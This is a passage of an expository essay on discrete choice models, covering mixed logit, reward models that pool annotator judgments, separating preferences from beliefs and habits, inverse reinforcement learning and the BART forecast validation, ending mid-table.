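In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported decoy effects in choices between products such as cars and beers. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that these effects largely disappeared when people saw or tasted the options instead of reading numbers about them. Choice experiments usually describe options in numbers, so analysts have another reason to keep dominated options off the menus they use for estimation.

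To model a decoy, the analyst has to let an option's utility depend on what else is on the menu. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, describe a very general model, sometimes called "mother logit", in which the utility of each option can depend on the attributes of every other. They consider it useful for testing the ordinary logit, but its probabilities need not be consistent with utility maximisation. The analyst can measure the taxi's effect as a decoy by adding a term for its presence to the car's utility, but can't tell from the choices whether the menu with the taxi or the one without it better shows how much people want to drive.

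### When tastes differ

In the basic logit model, everyone has the same coefficients. Suppose instead that half of the commuters have log-odds of +2 for the car over the bus and half have −2. Members of the first group drive 88% of the time and members of the second 12%, so the average is 50%. A model that pools the two groups estimates log-odds of 0, which wrongly implies that commuters are indifferent between the car and the bus.

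The pooled estimate may also differ from the average of the groups' log-odds. If half of the commuters have log-odds of driving of 0 and the other half have log-odds of 4, the two groups drive 50% and 98% of the time. The overall share is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05, while the average of the two groups' log-odds is 2. The logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so strong preferences affect the overall share less than they affect the average log-odds.

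Differing tastes also break IIA in the overall shares, even when each person's choices obey it. If the groups with log-odds of +2 and −2 are offered a second, identical bus with its own independent random term, the share of drivers falls from 88% to 79% in the first group and from 12% to 6% in the second. The overall share falls from 50% to 43%, rather than to the 33% that IIA would imply, because the new bus mostly attracts people who were already taking the bus. With log-odds of +5 and −5, the overall share would fall only to 49.5%.

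The mixed logit model averages the logit formula over a distribution of coefficients, g(b):

P(i) = ∫ L(i; b) · g(b) db

Here L(i; b) is the ordinary logit probability of option i for someone with coefficients b. If the same person makes several choices, the analyst multiplies the logit probabilities of those choices before averaging, because the person's coefficients stay the same. Two choices by a commuter with log-odds of either +2 or −2 match 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent, so repeated choices can reveal a split in preferences that single choices would not.

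The integral usually has no closed form, so analysts approximate it by simulation. The computer draws perhaps 250 sets of coefficients from a trial distribution, calculates the probability of a person's choices with each set, and averages the results. It then adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to maximize the simulated log-likelihood of everyone's choices. McFadden and Train recommend reusing the same underlying random numbers throughout, since new ones would make the likelihood jump at every step. The number of draws also has to grow faster than the square root of the sample size, because the logarithm of the average is a biased estimate of the log-probability, even though the average is an unbiased estimate of the probability.

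McFadden and Train illustrate the method with 4,654 people who each chose among six hypothetical vehicles. The coefficient for luggage space has a normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 6.0. Taken literally, this implies that 39% of people would prefer less luggage space, which is hard to believe. McFadden and Train suspect that the large spreads in their model partly reflect correlations between the vehicles' unobserved attributes. An analyst can rule out the wrong sign by choosing another distribution, such as the lognormal, but then the data can't contradict that choice.

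Differences in taste are hard to detect when each person makes only one choice. McFadden and Train simulated 1,000 choosers, half with a coefficient of −0.5 and half with 1.5, and tested for variation in taste at the 5% significance level. The test detected the variation in 8% of samples. They explain that this kind of variation looks much like extra noise.

Analysts can also assume that people fall into a few groups, called latent classes, and that everyone in a class has the same coefficients. They estimate the size and coefficients of each class without knowing who belongs to it. If two equally large classes have log-odds of driving of +2 and −2, someone observed driving on one trip has an 88% chance of belonging to the first class, and someone observed driving on two trips out of two has a 98% chance. The analyst has to choose the number of classes, and the classes may be only a convenient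 approximation to tastes that vary continuously.

### How much a mixture can represent

McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. They note that the theorem does not specify which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and that the data may not be enough to estimate the resulting model. The theorem does not cover decoy effects, because no random utility model produces them.

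The theorem also lets the analyst add as many functions of the attributes as necessary. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) stresses that the theorem needs a rich class of utilities, such as polynomials of high degree, while many applied models use only weighted sums of the attributes. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, studied this restriction for an analyst who has a fixed list of options and wants to predict choices from different menus. They showed that for weighted sums to suffice, the number of attributes must in general be at least the number of options minus one.

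For example, three drinks might differ only in sweetness. A weighted sum can represent both people who like the sweetest drink best and people who like it least. If the middle drink has its own constant, the model can also represent people who like that drink best or people who like it least, but one constant can't represent both groups. Adding squared sweetness as a second attribute allows the model to represent both.

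Chang and colleagues applied their result to DVD sales, with four options and two attributes. Linear mixed logit models could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. They illustrate the consequences with a shop that has to drop one of two products. A quarter of its customers would buy nothing without product 2, but the model predicts that most of them would switch to other products. The shop therefore drops product 2 and loses those sales.

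Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, drops another assumption, the one about the distribution of the random terms. For choices between two options, it finds the weights that give the chosen option the higher systematic utility as often as possible. In the bus company's data on 200 commuters, any value of time between $12 and $18 an hour correctly predicts 120 choices, while values outside this range correctly predict only 100. The method requires only that people choose the option with the higher systematic utility more than half the time, so the random terms can be more spread out on some menus than on others. However, it doesn't provide choice probabilities, and in this example it gives a range instead of the logit estimate of $16. Halving the error also takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit model.

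### Reward models that pool annotators

AI developers fit a two-option logit model to people's judgments of chatbot answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a neural network, to give each answer a number r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Machine learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The reward r replaces systematic utility, and the network calculates it from the text instead of from a short list of attributes. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high rewards while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

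The formula describes one chooser, but the data usually come from many. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate utility with Gumbel random terms, so each annotator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula. The single reward model then has to fit the average of their choice probabilities.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, given unlimited data on all pairs of answers and a separate reward for each answer. An answer's Borda count is the average proportion of comparisons it wins against the others. Voting theorists have studied this ranking rule since the 18th century.

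Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher reward. An answer's reward works like an option-specific constant, so at the maximum of the likelihood, the answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The result follows because the predicted win rate against a fixed set of answers rises with the reward.

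Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer C is a clumsier paraphrase of B.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest reward because it beats its own paraphrase, C, every time. The model predicts that B wins 58% of comparisons with A, when it actually wins 40%. Without C, A would have had the higher reward. This reversal comes from fitting a single scale to two groups of annotators. It resembles a decoy effect, although no annotator has changed her mind.

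Chatbots produce many paraphrases, so the ranking can depend on how many versions of an answer the developer happened to sample. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so that adding a near-copy hardly changes the rewards. This guarantee holds only if nearly identical answers win at nearly the same rates, so it may not help with a paraphrase that everyone finds worse. The developer also has to define how similar two answers are.

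Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they don't have a separate reward for each answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can give the lower reward to the answer in a pair that every annotator prefers. The weights that fit most of the other comparisons may get that pair wrong.

Borda count can also differ from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users are richer and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

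They show that the two rankings agree if the unrecorded differences between annotators affect every answer independently and in the same way. In general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. For example, a 74% win rate could come from a population with average log-odds of 1.05 or from one with average log-odds of 2.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained chatbot. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers answer x to answer y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), so β is the scale. If each user supplies one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so some population would get only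 about 40% of the achievable average utility. The bound increases with β because people with moderate and strong preferences make nearly the same choices when the scale is large.

The worst-case distortion for RLHF is at least about β, even if training can change the chatbot without limit. When the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how the developer selects the pairs. Typical losses may be much smaller, since these are worst cases over all possible populations.

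An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the β/2 bound. It uses no reward model and searches for a way of answering, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. In the three-answer example, it would always give A. The corresponding voting rule is the maximal lottery, the subject of *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Exact copies of an answer don't affect this rule, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

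Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed keeping the reward model but giving each answer a distribution of rewards, which is wide when annotators seem to disagree. One of their versions is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each answer. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then checked which answers the reward models rated higher on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

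| Reward model | Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Agrees with annotators on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores an answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Without this scoring rule, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so modelling the distribution did not help by itself. The researchers tested the reward models' preferences but did not use the models to train a chatbot.

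Developers can learn more if they record who made each comparison, whether the raters are paid annotators or a panel of physicians. With only one comparison per person, they can't tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator, under mild conditions on the form of their preferences. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling ratings yields an average rater who matches no actual annotator. It uses partial pooling instead, which estimates each rater separately but pulls the estimates towards the group average, most strongly for raters with little data. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each rater when they disagree.

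## Telling preferences from beliefs, habits and mistakes

When a commuter pays $2 to save ten minutes, an analyst may conclude that ten minutes are worth at least $2 to her. This assumes that she knew the slower trip was available and believed the faster one would save about ten minutes. It also assumes that, apart from random noise, she took the trip she judged better, and that she chose it because she wanted it, not out of duty or habit.

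People who overlook an option violate the first assumption, and analysts can sometimes detect this by asking them which options they considered. The other three are harder to check, because differences in beliefs, habits or errors can affect choices in the same way as differences in what people want.

### The doctor's threshold

A doctor has to decide whether to treat patients who may have a disease. Let p be the probability of disease in her judgement, M the cost to her of missing a case and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not treating has an expected cost of p × M. She therefore treats when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or

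p > F / (F + M)

Her threshold is 20% if a missed case is, in her view, four times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

Suppose an analyst knows each patient's true risk and finds that the doctor treats whenever this risk exceeds 20%. She may weigh the errors four to one and judge the risks correctly. She may also weigh them equally and believe that a patient with a true risk of 20% has a risk of 50%. Other combinations work too:

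| Cost of a missed case, in false alarms | Her belief about a patient whose true risk is 20% |
|---|---|
| 8 | 11% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

The doctors in all of these rows make the same decision about every patient, as long as their beliefs rise with the true risk. But if the hospital installed a calculator that displayed accurate risks, the doctor in the second row would carry on as before, while the doctor in the last row would stop treating patients with risks between 20% and 50%.

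Adding a random term doesn't solve the problem. In a logit model, the log-odds of treating are p × M − (1 − p) × F. If the observed log-odds at some level of true risk are L, then the belief

p = (L + F) / (M + F)

reproduces them exactly. The analyst can choose almost any M and F and find beliefs to match, provided that L lies between −F and M.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from experimental economics. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people want to be fair. Manski calculated the best offer for proposers with two possible goals and three possible beliefs. For a sum of $12, the results are:

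| The proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if she wants only money for herself | Offer if she cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types of proposer offer half, and two of those four are entirely selfish.

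### Measuring beliefs separately

To separate preferences from beliefs, economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski considers this assumption implausible in many settings. A student who wants to know how much a degree would raise her income faces the same problem as a labour economist, and labour economists disagree about the answer. Wrong assumptions about beliefs can lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. If students ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that students don't care about earnings.

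Manski's remedy is to ask people for their beliefs as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents for the percent chance that they will, for example, lose their jobs or be victims of crime. The hospital could ask the doctor to estimate each patient's risk before she decides. If she puts it at 50% for the patients she is undecided about, she considers the two errors equally bad.

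The economist Andrew Caplin traces experimental work on measuring beliefs to Brier in 1950. Brier's scoring rule gives people a reason to report honestly. Someone who reports a probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If her actual belief is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest at q = p. The incentive works as long as she wants to minimise her average penalty and has no other stake in the answer. A doctor who expects to have to justify her treatments might still overstate the risks.

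People may also have only a vague idea of a probability, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. If the doctor puts the risk of her borderline patients at 15% to 30%, her decisions imply that she considers a missed case 2.3 to 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers can also ask a language model for its probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* before they estimate how heavily the model weighs each kind of error.

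### Choices with later consequences

Many choices affect a person's later options and costs. In 1987, the economist John Rust published a model of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace the engine of each bus. Replacing an engine was expensive immediately but reduced later running costs and the risk of a breakdown.

In such a model, the value of an option includes the utility that the chooser expects later. Let x be the state of the engine, such as its mileage, and let u(i, x) be this month's utility from option i. Then

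v(i, x) = u(i, x) + β × (expected highest utility next month, given i and x)

The discount factor β is the weight given to next month's utility relative to this month's. If the random terms are Gumbel-distributed, the expected highest utility is the log-sum plus 0.58, and the choice probabilities follow the logit formula with v in place of V.

Suppose engines are either new or worn. A new engine has a 10% chance of becoming worn in any month, a worn engine stays worn until it is replaced, and a replacement engine starts the next month as new. The manager replaces 20% of worn engines and 2% of new ones each month. The analyst wants to know the cost of a replacement and the extra monthly cost of running a worn engine, both in units of utility.

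A replacement costs the same and has the same result whatever the state of the old engine, so v(replace) is the same in both states. The log-sum in state x equals v(replace) − ln P(replace in state x). The advantage of starting next month with a new engine instead of a worn one is therefore ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30. For a worn engine, the log-odds of replacement are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39, so

−1.39 = u(replace) − u(keep a worn engine) + 2.30β

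The equation for new engines is similar, except that keeping a new engine carries only a 10% risk of losing the advantage:

−3.89 = u(replace) − u(keep a new engine) + 0.23β

These are two equations with three unknowns: the two costs and β. Each row of this table fits the replacement rates perfectly:

| Discount factor β | Extra monthly cost of a worn engine | Cost of a replacement | Share of worn engines replaced each month if replacements permanently cost 1 unit more |
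|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 3.89 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 4.01 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.12 | 14% |

A manager who ignores the future must find worn engines very costly, or he would not replace so many. A patient manager replaces them at the same rate because small monthly savings add up. If the price rose permanently, the patient manager would cut back on replacements less than the other, because he can't avoid the higher price by waiting.

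Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that this problem is general. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random terms, and the present and future utility of one option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data, but with a different discount factor, a different set fits equally well. Data from someone who plans ahead are therefore always compatible with a model of someone who doesn't. The proof assumes that people correctly anticipate how their choices affect later states, so an analyst who doubts this has another unknown.

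Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that most work on recovering utilities in such models treats the other components as known. Researchers usually set the discount factor at a plausible value. Or they can look for something that affects the future without affecting present utility. For example, two depots might have the same engines and the same monthly costs, but engines wear out faster at one of them because its routes are hilly. A manager who ignored the future (β = 0) would replace engines at the same rate in both depots, so a difference would be evidence of planning. Abbring (2020) shows that, contrary to common intuition, such a restriction does not in general determine a single discount factor. But it does rule out some patterns of choice, so data can refute it.

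### Habits

Past choices can matter as well as future ones. In the earlier example, where half of the commuters have log-odds of +2 for the car and half have −2, two choices by the same commuter match 79% of the time. If instead all commuters have the same tastes but tend to repeat the previous day's choice, with log-odds of 1.32 in favour of repeating it, their choices on consecutive days also match 79% of the time. So with two days of data, the analyst can't tell lasting differences in taste from habit.

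Three days of choices are enough to distinguish fixed tastes from habit. Among commuters who took the bus on Monday and the car on Tuesday, half drive on Wednesday if tastes are fixed, because the two earlier choices cancel out, and 79% drive if only the previous day's choice matters. But a population may well contain both fixed tastes and habits, and the analyst then needs longer records or an outside event that breaks the routine.

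In 2014 a strike on the London Underground forced some commuters to change their routes. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems studied these commuters' travel-card records and found that a small but significant share did not return to their old routes afterwards. The earlier choices of those who kept their new routes had apparently not revealed which route they would prefer once they knew the alternatives.

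### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists have developed a similar method for inferring goals from sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and estimates the reward. Its maximum-entropy version, published by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, assumes that a driver takes a route with probability

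P(route) = exp(R(route)) / (sum of exp(R) over all routes)

where R is the total reward of the route, usually a weighted sum of features such as minutes and turns. This is the logit formula with whole routes as the options, so the best-fitting weights again make the predicted averages of the features equal the observed ones.

It also has the same form as Rust's model. Suppose a driver goes from A to B and then from B to her destination, earning rewards r1 and r2. Let S(A) and S(B) be the log-sums of the rewards of all the routes from A and from B to the destination. If β is 1, Rust's model gives the first step a probability of exp(r1 + S(B) − S(A)) and the second a probability of exp(r2 − S(B)). When we multiply them, S(B) cancels:

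P(route) = exp(r1 + r2 − S(A)) = exp(R(route)) / exp(S(A))

By definition, exp(S(A)) is the sum of exp(R) over all routes from A. The calculation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, and the two formulas can differ when an action has more than one.

The method therefore shares the weaknesses of the logit model. If two routes differ by only one side street, the formula counts them as separate options with independent random terms, like the red and blue buses. It also treats every error as random noise, so a driver with an outdated map who takes the same slow road every morning will appear to like that road. More observations of her will make the analyst more confident that she does.

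### Separating goals from errors

An analyst who tries to estimate a person's errors along with her goals cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and includes all her biases. They assume that the analyst knows her complete policy, p(R), meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, but does not observe R or p separately.

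Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces this policy whatever the goals are. Some of these explanations are absurd. For a commuter who drives every day, they include:

- She has no goals at all, and her planner simply makes her drive.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of what a sensible observer would think, and always does the opposite of what would serve her goals.

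The last explanation can fit anyone's behaviour. If −p is a planner that treats each goal as its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same actions as p applied to R. The logit model has the same ambiguity because its probabilities depend on V/s, where s is the scale of the random term, so reversing the signs of both V and s leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts avoid the problem by requiring s to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

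When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. The absurd explanations are only slightly longer than that program, since each adds a few simple instructions to the policy. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds very little length. A preference for short programs therefore doesn't rule out these explanations, at least in any reasonable programming language.

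Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer. They point out that such an account would have to specify the size of every bias, for instance why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

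These considerations suggest that a sensible account of human behaviour is complex, but the behaviour is complex too. If brains combine goals with fallible planning, describing that process might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The same argument might also count against using simplicity in physics, where most scientists find it useful for discovering laws, because a physicist could account for everything that has ever happened with an empty initial state and a law that lists every event. This reply is weaker against the reversed explanation, which is almost exactly as long as the original, so which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

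Another response is to look at how the person decides. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's thought process as a computer program could tell which goal she has, but only after establishing that a quantity labelled "probability of winning" actually functions as her estimate of that probability.

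We usually settle such questions by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This assumes that she pursues her goals competently when the situation is clear. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observations can't establish them. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes and so must share many of these assumptions. This gives them hope that a few of the assumptions, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

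### When attention is costly

Economists have tried to derive the errors from a theory of how people decide. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models people who don't know exactly what each option is worth and need effort to find out more. They choose what to learn about and how much, so they still make errors when avoiding them isn't worth the effort.

Suppose the commuter doesn't know how long each trip will take today. Let v(i) be the value of trip i today, P(i) the probability that she takes it on a day like this, and P0(i) the average of P(i) over all kinds of day. If P(i) always equals P0(i), she has learned nothing. Matějka and McKay measure the cost of information as

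λ × average over days of [sum over options of P(i) × ln(P(i) / P0(i))]

Apart from λ, the price of information, this quantity is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask. She maximises the average value of her trips minus this cost. At the maximum, v(i) − λ × ln(P(i)/P0(i)) must be the same for every option she uses, which gives

P(i) = P0(i) × exp(v(i)/λ) / (sum of P0(j) × exp(v(j)/λ) over all options j)

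If the options look alike before she investigates, all the P0 are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary logit formula.

The estimated weight on minutes is then the value she places on a minute divided by λ, which measures how hard it is for her to get information about the trips. This difficulty affects the scale of the coefficients, but the ratio of the weights on minutes and dollars still gives her willingness to pay. A clearer timetable that halved λ would double all the coefficients without changing her tastes.

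Option-specific constants also change meaning, because they now reflect only what the traveller expects before checking the day's conditions. If she expects the car to be better and takes it on 80% of all days, its constant relative to the bus is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With a weight of 0.08 per minute, this is equivalent to a saving of 17 minutes, which an analyst might mistake for a liking for the car itself. The constant would change if the bus became reliably faster.

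The theory also treats duplicates sensibly. Someone who knows that the red bus and the blue bus are identical can ignore one of them, so a second bus doesn't take passengers from the car. Her expected payoff after subtracting the cost of information is the average over days of

λ × ln(sum of P0(i) × exp(v(i)/λ))

Unlike the ordinary log-sum, this formula uses weights that add up to one, so listing the same trip twice doesn't create an apparent benefit. Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows. The new option may give the chooser a reason to gather information, which may then favour an option she had neglected.

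A good fit can't establish that the randomness comes from limited attention. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that, for a given set of initial beliefs and a suitable measure of the cost of information, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive random terms. The analyst can look for further evidence by changing the initial beliefs or the cost of information. For example, a clearer timetable should make a commuter's choices more consistent if the randomness comes from limited attention, but not if the random term stands for a bad knee.

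### Choosing something without benefiting from it

Even a well-informed person who makes no mistakes may choose something that doesn't benefit her. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that economists use the word "preference" for too many things: what a person chooses, what she considers best overall and what makes her better off. He distinguished sympathy, where other people's suffering upsets you and so helping them also makes you feel better, from commitment, where you help because you think it is right, even though you expect to be worse off.

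A commuter acts from commitment if she takes the bus for the sake of the climate even though she would be happier driving. An analyst can add emissions to her utility function and predict her choices well. But the log-sum will then count the lower emissions as a personal gain to her, like a cheaper fare, although she regards taking the bus as a sacrifice.

Sen also described a polite guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. Adding the second apple makes the guest more likely to take one, which looks like a decoy effect, but the guest isn't confused. The analyst can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. Only someone who knows about manners would think to do this, because the record of choices doesn't show which differences between menus matter.

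In 2008, John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguished the preferences that best explain people's actions from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests. They listed five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: people accept a default instead of choosing actively, the choice is complex, they have little experience with it, marketers are trying to influence them, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Retirement saving often involves all five. Many more employees join a savings plan when their employer enrols them automatically, with the option to leave, than when they have to sign up. The same employee may therefore appear to want to save only if enrolment is automatic.

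In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without deciding what people really want. They treat defaults and similar features as part of the circumstances of a choice. One option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. For example, a commuter might pay up to $3 extra to save ten minutes when a ticket machine preselects the faster trip, but only up to $2 when it preselects the slower one. By this standard, she is better off with the faster trip for an extra $1.50, but the method doesn't rank the two trips if the faster one costs an extra $2.50.

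Bernheim and Rangel also allow the analyst to discard choices made under a clear misunderstanding. For example, an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right has misjudged where the traffic is, so the choice does not reveal a preference for that outcome. Discarding such choices leaves fewer uncertain cases, but it requires evidence about what people noticed or understood. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for ranking options also needs some adjustment for logit models, which give every option a positive probability. Taken literally, the rule would never rank any option above another.

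### Utility as a summary or as a state of mind

Some economists deny that utility has to describe anything in the chooser's mind. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by treating him as if he had solved the equations of motion, although he has never seen them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later defended a similar view of economics, in which utility only summarises choices, so evidence about the brain can't refute it.

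On this as-if reading, a weight of 0.08 per minute describes a pattern in the commuter's choices, and it is correct if it predicts her other choices. An analyst can interpret weights estimated from the choices of a firm or a language model in the same way, without deciding whether it has a mind. Saying that a person wants to save time and saying that she wants to waste it but always fails are then two ways of describing the same pattern.

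On the mental-state reading, the coefficients measure a mental state, such as a desire or an evaluation, that helps cause the chooser's choices. This claim is stronger and would explain more. If the commuter wants to save time, we can expect her to be annoyed by delays, look for short cuts, and regret taking the slow road once she sees an accurate map. Someone who wanted to waste time would not regret it. Her reactions and stated reasons are therefore evidence about her mental state, though interpreting them still requires assumptions about how competent and honest she is.

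The as-if reading leaves open what people really want, but we still need to separate preferences from beliefs. A hospital may only want to predict how many patients the doctor will treat once she has the risk calculator, but it still has to know whether her 20% threshold came from how bad she considers each kind of error or from her estimates of the risk.

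## Checking the estimates against later behaviour

On the as-if reading, utility only summarises choices, so good coefficients are those that predict further choices. Anyone who thinks the coefficients measure what a person wants should also expect them to predict those choices.

A good fit to the choices used for estimation is weak evidence that a model will predict later ones, because the analyst picked the coefficients to maximise that fit. Adding an attribute can't lower the maximum log-likelihood. In large samples, even an attribute that has no effect on choices raises it by 0.5 on average, because its coefficient fits chance patterns in the data. The same coefficient then lowers the log-likelihood of an equally large set of new choices by about 0.5 on average. In the bus company's data on 200 commuters, minutes and dollars together raised the log-likelihood by 4.03. An analyst who instead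 used eight digits of each commuter's phone number as attributes could expect a gain of about 4, but the fitted model would on average predict the choices of another 200 commuters worse than a coin toss.

### Harder tests than fit

The least demanding check is to hold out some menus. If each person answers twelve, the analyst estimates the coefficients from ten and predicts the choices on the other two. This exposes irrelevant predictors such as the phone numbers, but held-out menus usually resemble those used for estimation. In the earlier records, where the car always cost 15 cents per minute saved, three very different pairs of weights all predicted that 73% of commuters would drive. All three would do equally well on held-out records with the same pattern.

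Predicting a new population or a later period is harder, because the weights and the scale may have changed. Suppose an analyst estimates a model from people like Clara and applies it to a city of people like David, whose coefficients are half as large. The model predicts that 88% will pay $2 to save 20 minutes, but only 73% do. It predicts that 31% will pay $4 to save 10 minutes, but 40% do. The forecasts are poor even though both groups value a minute at 27 cents. The analyst can find the cause by plotting the observed log-odds (1.0 and −0.4) against the predicted ones (2.0 and −0.8). The points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5, so only the scale is wrong.

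The hardest test is a change in the options, such as a new product or a price outside the old range. For example, people's choices when offered a saving of 20 minutes for $1 would show that at least two of the three pairs of weights are wrong. For an entirely new option, the analyst also has to guess its constant and which existing options people will leave for it.

### The BART forecast

McFadden looked for a test of this kind in the early 1970s, when the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway, was under construction around San Francisco. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), his essay for Access Magazine, he recalls that his group surveyed travellers in 1972 and, on a larger scale, in 1973, then interviewed the same people in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast, based loosely on gravity models, was that BART would carry about 15% of trips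 to work. McFadden's group forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

The project's own reports give less favourable results. Kenneth Train described the test in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He estimated a logit model with 22 coefficients from 771 workers, who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. The model fitted well, with a likelihood ratio index of 0.44, and correctly predicted 68% of the choices, compared with 56% for guessing that everyone drove alone.

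Train then needed constants for BART, a railway that nobody in these data had used. He assumed that walking to BART had the same unrecorded advantages and drawbacks as walking to a bus, and that driving to BART resembled driving to a bus. He used these constants to calculate choice probabilities for a sample of workers surveyed after BART opened, then averaged them.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual without walking to BART |
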